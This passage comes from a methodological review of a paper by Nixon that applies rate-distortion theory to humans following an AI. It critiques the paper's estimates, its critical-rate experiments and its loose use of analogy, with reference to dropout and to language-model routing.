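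The paper does best on estimation. To estimate how much the rate falls when successive steps are related, Nixon used 50,000 simulated runs and a standard correction for bias. As a null model, Nixon also tried the method on two agents with identical classes, where the true answer is zero, and got 0.030 bits. This is larger than the estimate for the main example, which was 0.024 bits. Nixon reports both figures and says that the estimate should be treated as qualitative.

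Another experiment gives the critical rate little support. Nixon looked for the lowest whole number of bits per step that kept distortion below a limit, and tightened the limit as the histories got longer:

| Longest history | Possible histories | R_crit | Bits needed in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 0.43 | 5 |
| 3 | 156 | 0.79 | 8 |
| 4 | 781 | 1.43 | 10 |
| 5 | 3,906 | 2.29 | 12 |

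The last column is just enough to give every history its own number, as if B contributed nothing. Nixon presents this experiment as an illustration, not proof.

The paper limits the agents' memory but not how long they can take to work something out. This omission matters because a person who has received every relevant fact from an AI may still be unable to see what follows from them. Nixon acknowledges that the time needed to find the classes can grow exponentially with memory.

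Without the formalism, the paper would lose its predictions about the simulations. In one simulation, an agent listens for clues about which of two doors hides a tiger. Distortion stayed above 0.3 at rates below R_crit, which was about 1.05 bits, and fell below 0.02 at 3 bits. The section on alignment would lose nothing that anyone can test yet, because nobody knows how to count the classes of a person or a large language model. Nixon acknowledges this, and includes tables that separate proved results from arguments and qualitative suggestions. The remaining idea, that people need more help to follow an AI that notices more than they do, is reasonable without the theorem.

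### When a loose analogy is acceptable

An analogy can be useful before anyone has proved a theorem. Treating people as channels led Hick and Miller to make careful measurements, which remained useful after parts of the analogy failed. An author who uses an analogy should label it as one, use it to suggest something testable, and not borrow a number or an impossibility result from the original theory.

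Lipton and Steinhardt praise the paper that introduced dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a neural network. The paper compares the method with sexual reproduction at some length, but only in a section labelled "Motivation". Readers can ignore that section and still test whether dropout works.

Nixon is less consistent. In an appendix, Nixon compares the theory with a system that decides when to pass a question from a weaker language model to a stronger one, and clearly calls this an analogy, but then says that one method's better performance "confirms the theory". Nixon never calculates a critical rate for either method, so there was no prediction for the result to confirm.
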